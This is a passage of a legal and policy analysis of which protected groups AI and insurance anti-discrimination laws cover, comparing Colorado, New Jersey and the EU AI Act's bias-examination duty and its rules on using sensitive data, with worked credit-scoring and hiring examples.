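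An insurer can meet these conditions without intending to discriminate. For example, a car insurer's model might use credit scores and charge Hispanic drivers an average of $1,500 a year and other drivers $1,200. If claims and other costs are 10 percent higher for the Hispanic drivers, that would explain a premium of $1,320, and the insurer would probably violate the law unless it could explain the remaining $180. If costs were 25 percent higher, they would explain the whole gap, and the third condition would probably not be met. The law does not define a "reasonable" correlation, so real cases would be less clear.

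The insurance law lists disability as a protected class, but a life insurer may still use an applicant's disability or medical history if the information has a direct, actuarially sound relationship to the risk of illness or death.

| Class | 2021 insurance law | 2024 AI act |
|---|---|---|
| Race, color, national origin, ethnicity, religion, sex, disability | Named | Named |
| Sexual orientation, gender identity, gender expression | Named | Catch-all clause only |
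| Age, genetic information, limited English, reproductive health, veteran status | Omitted | Named |
| Marital status | Omitted | Catch-all clause only |

Leaving out age makes sense for life insurance, where a 70-year-old normally pays more than a 30-year-old because the risk of death is higher. The omission is harder to explain for marketing or claims handling, which the law also covers. This list would not stop an insurer from using a model to investigate older customers' claims more often, although other insurance rules might.

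The longer list of protected groups in Colorado's 2024 act would not have helped customers of insurers subject to the 2021 law, because the act treated those insurers as already in compliance.

### What remains in force in Colorado

The 2021 law is part of Colorado's insurance code, and the repeal of the state's AI act left it in place. The only part that has expired is its requirement for annual reports to the legislature, which ended in July 2025.

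The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), issued under the state's insurance law, sets governance and risk-management requirements for insurers that use outside data or models based on it. The regulation first covered individual life insurance and has also applied to private car insurance and health plans since October 15, 2025. Car and health insurers have had to show evidence of compliance on request since July 1, 2026, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025).

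How the law applies to other insurers, such as home insurers, is less certain. Its specific ban on discriminatory algorithms operates "pursuant to rules adopted by the commissioner", and this regulation does not cover home insurance. But the law's general ban on unfair discrimination has no such condition, and the law's definition of unfair discrimination includes algorithms. The commissioner could therefore argue that the general ban already applies to a home insurer's pricing model.

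Colorado's insurance law does not require insurers to ask customers about their race or other listed traits. Customers will rarely see what insurers send the commissioner about their models, because it is confidential. A customer who sues cannot obtain those documents from the state or use them in court. New York City requires testing for fewer classes but makes employers publish the results.

### New Jersey

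New Jersey applies its general Law Against Discrimination to AI. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* (January 2025) explains that the statute covers algorithms "in the same way" as other conduct, even if another company built the tool. The division's *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), in force since December 15, cover unintended effects on every class in the statute. One example is a hiring tool that scores women lower because their résumés list "women's field hockey" instead of "football". The division maintains that the rules codify existing law. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, describes a pending lawsuit that challenges the rules on the ground that they force businesses to make decisions based on race.

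### Naming groups or borrowing a list

Legislators who write their own list can tailor it to one field, as Colorado did by leaving age out of its insurance law. They can also protect a group without waiting for a court to decide that an older word covers it. Colorado's insurance law names sexual orientation, whereas the Texas act covers gay workers mainly because the US Supreme Court read "sex" in Title VII to include them. If Congress amended Title VII to reverse that reading, the Texas definition could shrink without any change to Colorado's.

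The drawback of a closed list is that legislators must update it separately. If Colorado added a class to its civil rights statute, the 2021 list for insurers' algorithms would not include that class until legislators amended it too. In Connecticut, the two AI sentences would immediately cover a class added to the main employment list, but not one added in a separate section, as sexual orientation was in 1991.

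New Jersey's rules incorporate the 1978 federal guidelines on hiring tests and apply them to every class in the state's statute. Because the rules cite the guidelines by year, the federal government's planned withdrawal of most of them should not remove them from New Jersey law.

A longer list of protected classes does not necessarily provide more protection. Texas covers more classes than Colorado's insurance law, but a company there can unintentionally disadvantage any of them without violating the state's AI act. A gay driver in Denver whose insurer's model unintentionally overcharges gay customers is better protected, because Colorado's insurance commissioner can act without proof of intent. Colorado's list does not include age, however, so it would not help a 62-year-old driver overcharged because of age.

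## Which groups the EU's bias-examination duty covers

Unlike the Texas act, the EU AI Act's main rule on biased data gives no examples of protected classes. That rule, Article 10(2), requires companies to look for bias that could harm people in certain ways, and other EU law largely determines which people are covered. The rule will apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring software, and from August 2, 2028, to high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices.

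The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text. Point (f) requires an examination for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, have a negative impact on fundamental rights, or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". Point (g) requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases identified.

New York City only requires employers to measure and publish unequal results, while an EU company that finds a relevant bias will have to take "appropriate" measures against it. Those measures don't have to eliminate the bias, and the article sets no minimum ratio between groups.

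### Which companies and which data

The duty applies to providers, which the act defines as companies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and then sell it or put it into use under their own name (Osborne Clarke, *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, 2026). A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is therefore a provider.

A bank that buys the model is a deployer and has no duty under Article 10. But before using a system to score people's credit, it must assess the effects on fundamental rights and identify the groups likely to be affected.

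The bias-examination duty applies only to high-risk systems. The act's list of stand-alone high-risk systems includes tools for hiring, school admissions, public benefits, policing and credit scoring. It also includes pricing for life and health insurance, but not for car insurance, which Colorado's 2021 law covers.

A provider must examine the training data from which the model learns, the validation data used to tune it, and the testing data used to check it before sale. If a system does not learn from data, for instance because experts wrote its rules, the duty covers only the testing data.

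Data from before the sale can't reveal every bias. Suppose a provider tests a hiring tool on local applicants, and two years later many refugees start applying. The tool may misread their foreign diplomas even though the original data showed no problem. Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, describes a regulatory gap for this "emergent" bias. Other articles of the act require providers to manage risks and monitor systems after sale, which should narrow the gap.

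The act also does not define "bias". Deman uses a definition from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which describes bias as repeatable errors that create unfair outcomes, such as favoring "one arbitrary group of users over others". Under that definition, a bias can concern any group, and point (f) narrows the duty based on the harm the bias is likely to do.

### Three kinds of harm, three sets of groups

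| The bias is likely to | Where the groups come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affect health and safety | No list | Software that calculates wrong doses for very heavy patients |
| Have a negative impact on fundamental rights | The EU Charter, which has an open-ended list | A benefits tool that flags people who write poor Dutch |
| Lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law | Equality directives and other EU laws, mostly with closed lists | A hiring tool that rejects applicants over 55 |

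The health and safety part is the broadest in one respect, because it applies whatever the harmed people have in common. In *FOA* (2014), a case about a Danish childminder who had lost his job, the EU Court of Justice held that EU law contains no general ban on discrimination at work because of obesity. He could win only if his weight amounted to a disability. But a provider of dosing software has to examine a bias against heavy patients whether or not their weight amounts to a disability.

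The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required providers to examine data for unspecified "possible biases". In the Council's 2022 version, the member states limited the examination to biases related to health and safety or to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The European Parliament added fundamental rights in 2023, and the final act kept the addition. A provider would therefore struggle to argue that the words on fundamental rights merely repeat those on discrimination.

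### The Charter's open list

Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination "based on any ground such as" those it lists:

- sex, race, color, ethnic or social origin, and genetic features
- language, religion or belief, and political or any other opinion
- membership of a national minority, property and birth
- disability, age and sexual orientation

The words "such as" mean that the Charter's list of protected grounds is not exhaustive. The list includes language, the ground that made Colorado's 2024 list unusual. The Charter also sets no minimum age, so a 25-year-old can be a victim of age discrimination.

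"Property" is the hardest protected ground to apply to AI. A credit model is meant to distinguish people who can repay from people who can't, so nearly every credit model puts poor applicants at a disadvantage. A difference in treatment is not discrimination if it is sufficiently justified; otherwise, almost no credit model would be lawful. A provider could reasonably conclude that its model may penalize a low income but not, for instance, an address in public housing that gives no information about the applicant's finances.

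The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. A private software company probably still has to examine its systems' impact on fundamental rights, even if it cannot itself violate Article 21, because Article 10 covers negative impacts on those rights, whoever causes them. The AI Act's stated purpose also includes protecting Charter rights against the harmful effects of AI systems, and most of those systems come from private companies.

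Article 21 covers nationality in a separate paragraph, which mainly protects EU citizens who live in another member state. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, as Deman recounts, the tax authorities used an algorithm from 2013 that gave higher fraud scores to applicants without Dutch nationality, and they wrongly accused tens of thousands of families. The EU directive on race excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, so to rely on it, a family from Morocco would have to show that nationality was a proxy for ethnic origin. A provider of such a system will have to examine the bias anyway, because it threatens other Charter rights, including the right to social security benefits.

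### The equality directives

EU directives are laws that each member state must carry out through its own legislation. The equality directives prohibit discrimination only on the grounds they list and, like US federal law, cover different grounds in different fields.

| Ground | Employment | Goods and services, including housing | Social security and health care | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
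| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes, for state social security and for health care sold as a service | Vocational training only |
| Religion or belief | Yes | No | No | Vocational training only |
| Disability | Yes | No | No | Vocational training only |
| Age | Yes | No | No | Vocational training only |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | No | No | Vocational training only |
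| Language, property, social origin, political opinion | No | No | No | No |

Four directives provide most of these protections. One from 2000 covers race in employment, social security, and goods and services, and another from the same year covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work. For sex, a 2006 directive covers employment and a 2004 directive covers goods and services, while an older one covers state social security.

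A landlord's screening tool that rejects Roma tenants violates rules that every member state must have. If it rejects gay tenants, the equality directives do not apply, and the tenants depend on national law. The provider must examine the tool for both biases, because the Charter lists both ethnic origin and sexual orientation.

Read literally, "discrimination prohibited under Union law" includes all discrimination prohibited by Article 21 of the Charter, because the Charter is Union law. A narrower reading would count only laws that prohibit the system's user, such as a landlord, from discriminating. The choice seldom matters for the examination, since the duty's reference to fundamental rights already covers the Charter.

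### A proposal pending since 2008

In July 2008, the Commission proposed a directive that would fill most of the gaps in the table. It would prohibit discrimination based on religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation in social protection, health care, education, and goods and services. The directive needs the agreement of all member states, which it has not received, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment* (2025).

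In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. It changed its mind after the Parliament and a large majority of governments objected, and told ministers in a letter that the directive was one of its priorities for 2026. Supporters also gained new evidence in October 2025, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) told the Council's working party that discrimination was more common in the fields that EU legislation does not yet cover.

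Germany, Italy and the Czech Republic still had reservations, according to Agence Europe's *Persistent deadlock in EU Council on proposed ‘anti-discrimination’ directive* (2025). The objections raised in the Council concerned the cost of accommodating disabled people and national control over education and social protection, among other things. Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, hoped for an agreement, but the directive remains a proposal. At the ministers' meeting of June 29, it was only an information item under "other business", according to the Council of the EU's *Employment, Social Policy, Health and Consumer Affairs Council* (2026).

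### A credit model that disadvantages older applicants

Suppose a company builds a model that scores applicants for loans of a few thousand euros. Most borrowers in its training data were of working age, and when their salaries stopped, they had usually lost their jobs and often missed payments. The model has therefore learned to lower an applicant's score when their salary stops, even if they have retired and now receive a pension.

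The company tests the model on the records of 2,000 past borrowers whose repayment outcomes it knows. It then retrains the model to count pensions as income and tests it again.

| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers in the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Repaid their loans | 900 | 800 |
| First model would approve | 830 | 500 |
| First model would approve, among those who repaid | 810 (90%) | 490 (61%) |
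| Retrained model would approve | 830 | 760 |
| Retrained model would approve, among those who repaid | 810 (90%) | 720 (90%) |

Whether either model counts as biased depends on the measure. Computer scientists say a model has "statistical parity" when it approves the same share of each group. Both models fail this test. The first approves 83 percent of one age group and 50 percent of the other, and the retrained model approves 83 and 76 percent. "Equalized odds" compares the groups' approval rates separately for people who repaid and people who did not. The first model fails this test too, but the retrained model passes because it approves 90 percent of good borrowers and 20 percent of bad ones in both groups. "Predictive parity" compares how many of the approved borrowers repaid. The first model looks fair on this measure, with about 98 percent repaying in both groups, while the retrained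 model does slightly worse, with 98 percent in one group and 95 in the other. The AI Act does not specify which measure a provider must use.

Another weakness of the test is that it includes only people who received loans in the past. If the lender used to turn away most pensioners, those it accepted may have been unusually good risks or unusually well connected, and so unrepresentative of other pensioners.

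Once Article 10 applies, the company must almost certainly examine the age bias, because the Charter covers age. The act's recital on credit scoring also mentions "historical patterns of discrimination" based on age (artificialintelligenceact.eu), though recitals only explain the law and aren't binding by themselves. The company can't defend itself by pointing out that the equality directives don't cover age in lending.

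Retraining the model would probably be an appropriate measure, and it costs little. If the company saw the gap and sold the first model unchanged, a national authority could fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a smaller company.

A pensioner rejected by a lender cannot claim compensation under the AI Act. She can complain to the market surveillance authority, which decides what to do, but she has to bring any claim against the lender under other law.

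The equality directives do not protect her, because they cover age discrimination only at work. If the same model had rejected her for a job, she could rely on the 2000 directive.

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, a newer law on consumer loans, probably does help. Under Article 6, the conditions for obtaining credit may not discriminate on any ground in Article 21 of the Charter. Member states had to apply the directive from November 20, 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages, and it allows different conditions if objective criteria justify them. The lender would find it hard to justify the first model, which rejects 39 percent of the older people who repaid. It could more easily justify the 7-point gap that remains after retraining, since older borrowers in its records repaid less often.

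This directive also changes the analysis under Article 10, because under it EU law now prohibits age discrimination in consumer credit. The equality directives in the table don't prohibit age discrimination in services, so a provider that consulted only those directives would miss this prohibition.

But a directive does not by itself create duties for a private lender, so the pensioner needs a national law that implements it. If her country has not passed one, she could try to rely on the Charter directly. In *Egenberger* (2018), the Court of Justice let a woman without a religion rely on Article 21 against a Protestant employer in Germany, because EU law already governed discrimination at work. The pensioner could argue that EU law now governs discrimination in consumer credit in the same way. The Court has not yet applied this reasoning to a credit score, and the argument would be weaker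 for a mortgage.

National law may protect more characteristics than EU law does. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited a credit company from scoring applicants by age, sex, native language and place of residence. The company had refused a man credit for an online purchase although he had no record of missed payments. Of those four characteristics, the EU equality directives covered only sex in lending, but Finnish law covered the other three.

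She would still need evidence. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated credit assessment can demand an explanation of how the company actually used their data. The explanation might show that her score fell because her salary ended. It would not show how other pensioners fared, and the AI Act does not entitle her to the provider's test results.

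### Does the act add to equality law?

Deman argues that the act plays only "a supporting role". She treats it as a product-safety law that deals with bias, a technical concept, and leaves discrimination, a legal concept, to the equality directives and the courts. An engineer can measure a gap in approval rates, but deciding whether the gap is discrimination requires judging comparisons and justifications that no data set contains, and the act offers no method for doing so.

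Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not itself prohibit discrimination. It refers to discrimination "prohibited under Union law", which other EU laws determine. It requires providers to examine their data for bias, but does not require a fair result. A provider that examined its data carefully and took reasonable measures could comply with the article and still sell a tool whose use turns out to be discriminatory.

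According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, existing legislation provides some protection but "is insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring". Equality law usually depends on a victim noticing discrimination and suing, whereas Article 10 requires someone to look for discrimination before anyone is harmed.

The duty also requires providers to examine bias that the equality directives do not cover. For example, software for grading secondary school exams might mark down pupils with dyslexia. None of the directives prohibits disability discrimination in ordinary schooling, so Deman's division of labor would leave this bias to national law. The provider must still examine it and take appropriate measures, because the Charter lists disability.

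The act's 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), fits this wider view. Its recitals say that correcting bias protects people from "the adverse effects of biases, including discrimination". The word "including" implies that bias can have other effects worth preventing. The recitals give the example of a permit-assessment tool that keeps certain groups from using public services.

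Deman is right about liability, because Article 10 gives nobody a new claim and makes no additional conduct discriminatory. But the AI Act does add to the equality directives on whose treatment a company must check, and it adds most for the grounds that the directives protect only at work.

### Groups that no list names

All these lists name characteristics that people recognize. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar, argues in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) that AI also sorts people into groups that nobody would think to protect. Some of these groups are familiar but seem trivial, such as dog owners, and others have no name, such as people who scroll through a web page at a certain speed. A model may deny people in these groups loans or jobs because of a statistical pattern in its data.

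Lawyers often justify protecting a characteristic by saying that it is immutable, meaning that a person cannot change it or should not have to. Wachter argues that algorithmic groups are immutable in practice. A person who doesn't know that scrolling speed affects her score, or what speed would improve it, can no more leave the group than change her age. The group's boundaries may also shift whenever the company retrains the model. Wachter concludes that existing law does not protect such groups, but that its reasons for protecting other groups apply to them too.

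The existing concept of indirect discrimination can cover some of these groups. For example, if older people scroll more slowly, an employer that rejects slow scrollers may be indirectly discriminating by age. Wachter is concerned with the remaining groups, whose members share no protected ground.

One reply is that equality law has a narrower purpose than preventing arbitrary decisions. In *A Theory of Discrimination Law* (2015), Tarunabh Khaitan argues that a ground deserves protection only if it divides people into groups with substantially different social advantages. Unlike women and ethnic minorities, dog owners have not faced disadvantage in many parts of life, and a dog owner refused by one lender can usually go to another. This reply is weaker if many lenders buy the same model, because the same people will then be refused by all of them.

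Wachter's theory would also be hard to apply, because a model that uses 20 yes-or-no variables can sort people into more than a million groups. A provider cannot test for bias against each one, and most would contain too few people to measure it. Legislators who accepted the theory would still need a rule for deciding which groups matter.

Other scholars doubt that longer lists of protected characteristics would solve the problem. Equality law focuses on whether a protected characteristic caused the disadvantage, and Langenbucher (2023) argues in *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI* that this focus is often poorly suited to algorithmic lending. She suggests developing principles of fair lending instead. The Consumer Credit Directive already contains one such rule: lenders may not use data from social networks to assess whether someone can repay. The rule protects everyone, including dog owners,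 but only when the data come from social networks.

Article 10 might cover some unnamed groups that the equality directives do not. If a medical system works badly for people whose scans come from an old machine, the provider must examine the bias because it affects those patients' health. For a system used in loan or job decisions, the provider would have to decide whether Article 21's "any ground such as" extends to scrolling speed. The European Court of Human Rights has read the similar words "other status" in its own convention broadly, and in *Clift v. United Kingdom* (2010) it applied them to a prisoner treated differently because of the length of his sentence. But scrolling speed is a less recognizable fact about a person than a prison sentence and is further from anything on the Charter's list. *FOA* also suggests that the Court of Justice is cautious about recognizing new grounds.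 A provider that did not examine bias against slow scrollers would probably not violate Article 10 unless they overlapped with a named group.

### Little guidance on which groups to test

The act's recitals give some indication of which groups the duty covers. The employment recital, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, lists as examples women, certain age groups, people with disabilities, and people of certain racial or ethnic origins or sexual orientation. The credit recital gives the same characteristics as examples. Neither recital mentions religion or language.

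More detail may come from harmonized standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to comply with the part of the act that the standard covers. The responsible committee, JTC 21, has been drafting standards on managing bias and on data set quality. Davenport, who convenes one of its working groups, goes through the requirements of Article 10 in his slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*.

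The standards are late, which the 2026 amendment gives as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. Even a finished standard may describe a method for choosing groups and leave the choice to the provider, since the relevant groups differ between a hiring tool in Malta and a medical scanner in Finland. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards bodies have little experience with fundamental rights and that affected groups have little say in the bodies' work.

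The amended act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the bias examination, but it does not require the guidelines to list groups. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions' use of personal data, treats algorithmic bias as a risk in its November 2025 guidance (EDPS, 2025), but that guidance concerns data protection law. The Commission planned a 2026 report on the race directive, focusing on discrimination by algorithms, according to dpa-AFX's *European Commission Adopts New EU Anti-Racism Strategy*.

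Until there is better guidance, a cautious provider would start with the grounds in Article 21 of the EU Charter, remove those that are very unlikely to matter for its system, and add any group whose health or safety the system might endanger. It would then need data on who belongs to each group. The AI Act lets providers process sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions.

### The new dates and the systems they leave out

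| High-risk system | Original date | Date since the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as hiring or credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| In a regulated product, such as a medical device | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Commission had proposed to start the rules a few months after it confirmed that standards were available. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) explains that the Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates because they wanted certainty. Providers will therefore have to comply in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment is largely cosmetic and only gives the EU more time.

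If a provider lawfully sells a system before the relevant date, the new rules apply to it only after its design changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas, selling one unit before that date is enough for the provider to keep selling the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

Under Article 10, the company with the credit model could therefore put it on the market in November 2027 without ever examining how it treats pensioners. National equality law and the Consumer Credit Directive would still apply to the lenders that use it.

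Much would then depend on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the model with one of a different type probably would count. Lenders also retrain their models on recent loans, sometimes every few months, which can create a new bias or remove an old one. A recital equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the act defines partly as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first official assessment of the system. A system sold before the deadline may never have had such an assessment, so it is unclear under this definition whether retraining it would count as a significant change.

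## Which sensitive data may be used to look for bias in the EU

To measure how its system treats a group, a provider has to know or estimate who belongs to that group. EU data protection law restricts some of that information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, prohibits companies from processing "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. Processing includes collecting, storing and analyzing. The special categories, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* gives in its notes, are:

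- racial or ethnic origin
- political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, and trade union membership
- genetic data, health data, and biometric data used to identify a person
- sex life and sexual orientation

A provider can't avoid the restriction by inferring sensitive data instead of collecting it. In *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian case about published declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that data which indirectly reveal sensitive facts, such as a partner's name, which can reveal sexual orientation, are also special-category data. Estimating applicants' ethnic origin from their surnames, as some American auditors do, is therefore probably restricted too.

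The GDPR lets a company process special-category data with a person's explicit consent. But consent is valid only if people give it freely, and job applicants may fear that a refusal will count against them. The maximum fine for processing this data unlawfully is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is more than the AI Act's maximum for failing to examine bias. A cautious provider without clear permission to use the data might therefore prefer not to test for bias.

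### Protected grounds and special categories

| Characteristic | Equality directives | EU Charter, Article 21 | Special category of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes | Yes, as health data |
| Age, sex | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political opinion | No | Yes | Yes |
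| Trade union membership | No | Not named | Yes |
| Genetic features | No | Yes | Yes |
| Language, property, social origin | No | Yes | No |

The lists differ because equality law restricts the reasons for treating people worse, while the GDPR restricts the collection and use of information that can endanger people when others hold it. Dutch population registers recorded religion before the Second World War, for example, and the German occupiers used them to find Jewish residents.

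Age and sex are the easiest grounds to test because a provider needs only an ordinary legal basis to use the data, not an exception for special categories. The provider of a lender's system could compare pensioners with younger borrowers using dates of birth already on file. Providers may therefore be tempted to test only for age and sex and ignore ethnic origin.

The GDPR treats political opinions and trade union membership as sensitive data, as it does religion, but the EU equality directives largely omit them. In 2020 a court in Bologna read "beliefs" in Italian law to include union activity, and held that Deliveroo's system for ranking couriers indirectly discriminated against those who went on strike. But in *LF v SCRL* (2022), the Court of Justice said that the EU directive on equality at work does not cover political or trade union beliefs. A provider whose hiring tool might mark down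 former union officials still has a reason to look for that bias, because its duty also covers fundamental rights, which under the Charter include the right to join a union. The provider would need sensitive data to find the bias, even though EU law might not prohibit the employer from acting on it.

The restricted category of health data is much broader than the protected ground of disability. A record of a broken wrist is health data, for example, but a wrist that heals normally is not a disability. A provider that knows only who took sick leave holds sensitive data, but it would have to ask for more to find out which applicants are disabled.

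A provider needs no special permission to use data on language, property or social origin, but this data may reveal something that does require permission. For example, if a provider asks applicants for their first language and many answer Romani, it has in effect recorded their ethnic origin.

### Article 4a and its six conditions

Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act gave only providers of high-risk systems permission to process special-category data. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the amending regulation replaced it with a new Article 4a. That regulation entered into force on July 27, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). The new permission already applies, although the duty to examine bias does not yet. According to a recital, this is so that providers can prepare for the duty lawfully.

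The EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process special-category data "exceptionally" and only as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. For example, a provider that can detect bias with answers from 2,000 applicants may not collect 50,000, and one that needs only broad ethnic groups may not ask where people's grandparents were born.

The provider must also meet all of these conditions:

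1. Other data, including synthetic (artificially generated) or anonymized data, would not allow it to detect and correct the bias effectively.
2. It limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymization, which means replacing names with codes.
3. It controls and documents access, so that only authorized people who are bound to confidentiality can see the data.
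4. It does not transmit the data to other parties or let them have access.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records state why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The ban on access by other parties could cause the most trouble. The GDPR's term, "third party," excludes contractors that handle data on a company's instructions, such as a cloud host. Article 4a uses "other parties" instead, so it is unclear whether the ban covers contractors. On a strict reading, an outside auditor of the kind New York City requires could see the provider's selection rates but not the data used to calculate them.

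The deletion rule protects people from a permanent register of their ethnic origin or health, but it also prevents a provider from keeping the data to test later versions of its system. If the provider finds no bias to correct, it doesn't have to delete the data until the retention period ends.

Article 4a adds to the GDPR instead of replacing it. The amended AI Act otherwise leaves data protection law unaffected (Article 2(7), reproduced in Osborne Clarke, 2026), so the provider must still, for example, inform people about the processing.

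### Permission beyond high-risk systems

The second paragraph of Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The same six conditions apply, and the bias they are looking for must be of the kinds that providers of high-risk systems have to examine. The text particularly mentions cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". For instance, a shop's fraud detector might flag mostly customers of one ethnic origin. Staff then check that group more often and so catch more fraud in it, and the next version of the detector is trained on those results.

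The recitals give two reasons for the extension. A deployer can introduce a bias the provider never saw, for example when a recruiter adds its own selection criteria to a neutral tool. Systems outside the high-risk list can also cause harm. The provider of a car insurance pricing model, for example, can now use sensitive data to check whether the model overcharges an ethnic minority. Police forces can also use the permission, according to the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a set of answers to member states' questions.

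None of these companies has to run such a test. The paragraph states that it "does not create any obligation" to detect or correct bias, so a car insurer that never tests for bias still complies with Article 4a.

Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to examine bias, but Article 4a provides only that they "may" use sensitive data to do so. This leaves open whether a provider can refuse to collect such data and rely on weaker evidence. It can probably choose its method, since Article 10 prescribes none. But it could hardly argue that a lack of data prevented it from examining ethnic bias when the act allowed it to obtain that data.

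### The objections and the final text

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) contained a looser rule. It would have let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data where "necessary", rather than "strictly necessary", and everyone else where "necessary and proportionate".

In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported the extension in principle in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*. They accepted that no list of high-risk systems can be complete, and that uncorrected bias may harm more people than the test data would put at risk. But they wanted narrower wording to prevent abuse.

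| What the two bodies recommended | The final text |
|---|---|
| Require strict necessity from everyone | Adopted |
| Limit the extension to the harms named in Article 10 | Adopted |
| State clearly whether the extension creates a duty | Adopted: it creates none |
| Give examples of systems outside the high-risk list | Partly adopted: a recital mentions tools that assess permit and licence applications |
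| Limit the extension to sufficiently serious risks | No separate threshold |

Without a threshold, the company decides, at least at first, whether a bias is serious enough. A dating app company could claim that it needs to record users' sexual orientation to test its recommendations for bias. It would have to name one of the harms in Article 10, and it could not reuse the data for advertising. But a regulator might learn of the claim only after the company had collected the data.

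The two bodies also stressed that data protection authorities should be the main supervisors of this processing. Article 4a does not mention these authorities, but they keep their powers under the GDPR.

AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, criticised the whole package of digital reforms as a weakening of existing standards in the guise of simplification. It also rejected the Commission's view that the changes were too technical to need an impact assessment. For sensitive data, the return to strict necessity addresses much of the concern about weaker standards, but the objection about procedure remains because nobody had estimated how many more companies would start to process such data.

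A different objection is that the permission may achieve little. In *Using Sensitive Data to Prevent Discrimination by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), written when Article 10(5) was still a draft, Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius accepted that the GDPR often prevents companies from testing for bias. But they pointed out that having sensitive data does not guarantee that a company will find or remove discrimination, and that storing it creates risks of leaks and misuse even if the company means well.

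The Commission has separately proposed new exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR, which the Council of European Dentists (2026) criticizes for how they could affect patients' data. One of these exceptions concerns AI, but it covers sensitive data that remain in a developer's files although the developer does not need them, whereas Article 4a covers data that a company needs for its test.

### Testing a hiring tool for bias by ethnic origin

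Suppose a Dutch company provides a recruiter in Rotterdam with a tool that shortlists job applicants. The company wants to know whether the tool disadvantages people of Moroccan or Turkish origin. Hiring tools are high-risk systems, so the first paragraph of Article 4a applies.

The company must start with less sensitive data. It tries three kinds:

- Anonymized records of past applicants do not help, because the recruiter never recorded ethnic origin.
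- The company writes 1,000 pairs of fictional résumés that differ only in the name, and the tool scores both versions alike. This shows that it does not react to names, but it could still react to schools, hobbies or career paths that differ between real groups.
- The recruiter knows some applicants' country of birth, but most of the younger applicants of Moroccan or Turkish origin were born in the Netherlands.

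The company records these results as its reasons for needing sensitive data. It also assesses the risks to applicants, as the GDPR requires for large-scale processing of this kind, and sets a six-month retention period.

The company then has to obtain the data without breaking the rule on other parties. If the recruiter asked applicants about their origin and passed on the answers, it would be transmitting special-category data. Instead, the recruiter emails past applicants a link to the company's own form, which explains the purpose and that answering is voluntary. Each link contains a code, so the company can match answers to the tool's decisions without using names. Three analysts have access, and the system logs every time they open the file.

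Of the people who answer, 2,000 are of Dutch origin and 400 of Moroccan or Turkish origin.

| | Dutch origin | Moroccan or Turkish origin | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool shortlists | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 72 of 400 (18%) | 0.60 |
| Retrained tool shortlists | 580 of 2,000 (29%) | 108 of 400 (27%) | 0.93 |

The analysts find that the original tool gave extra points for membership in traditional student fraternities, even though membership did not predict success at work and few applicants of Moroccan or Turkish origin had joined them. The company removes that variable and retrains the tool. The result is uncertain because people who ignored the email may have fared differently from those who answered.

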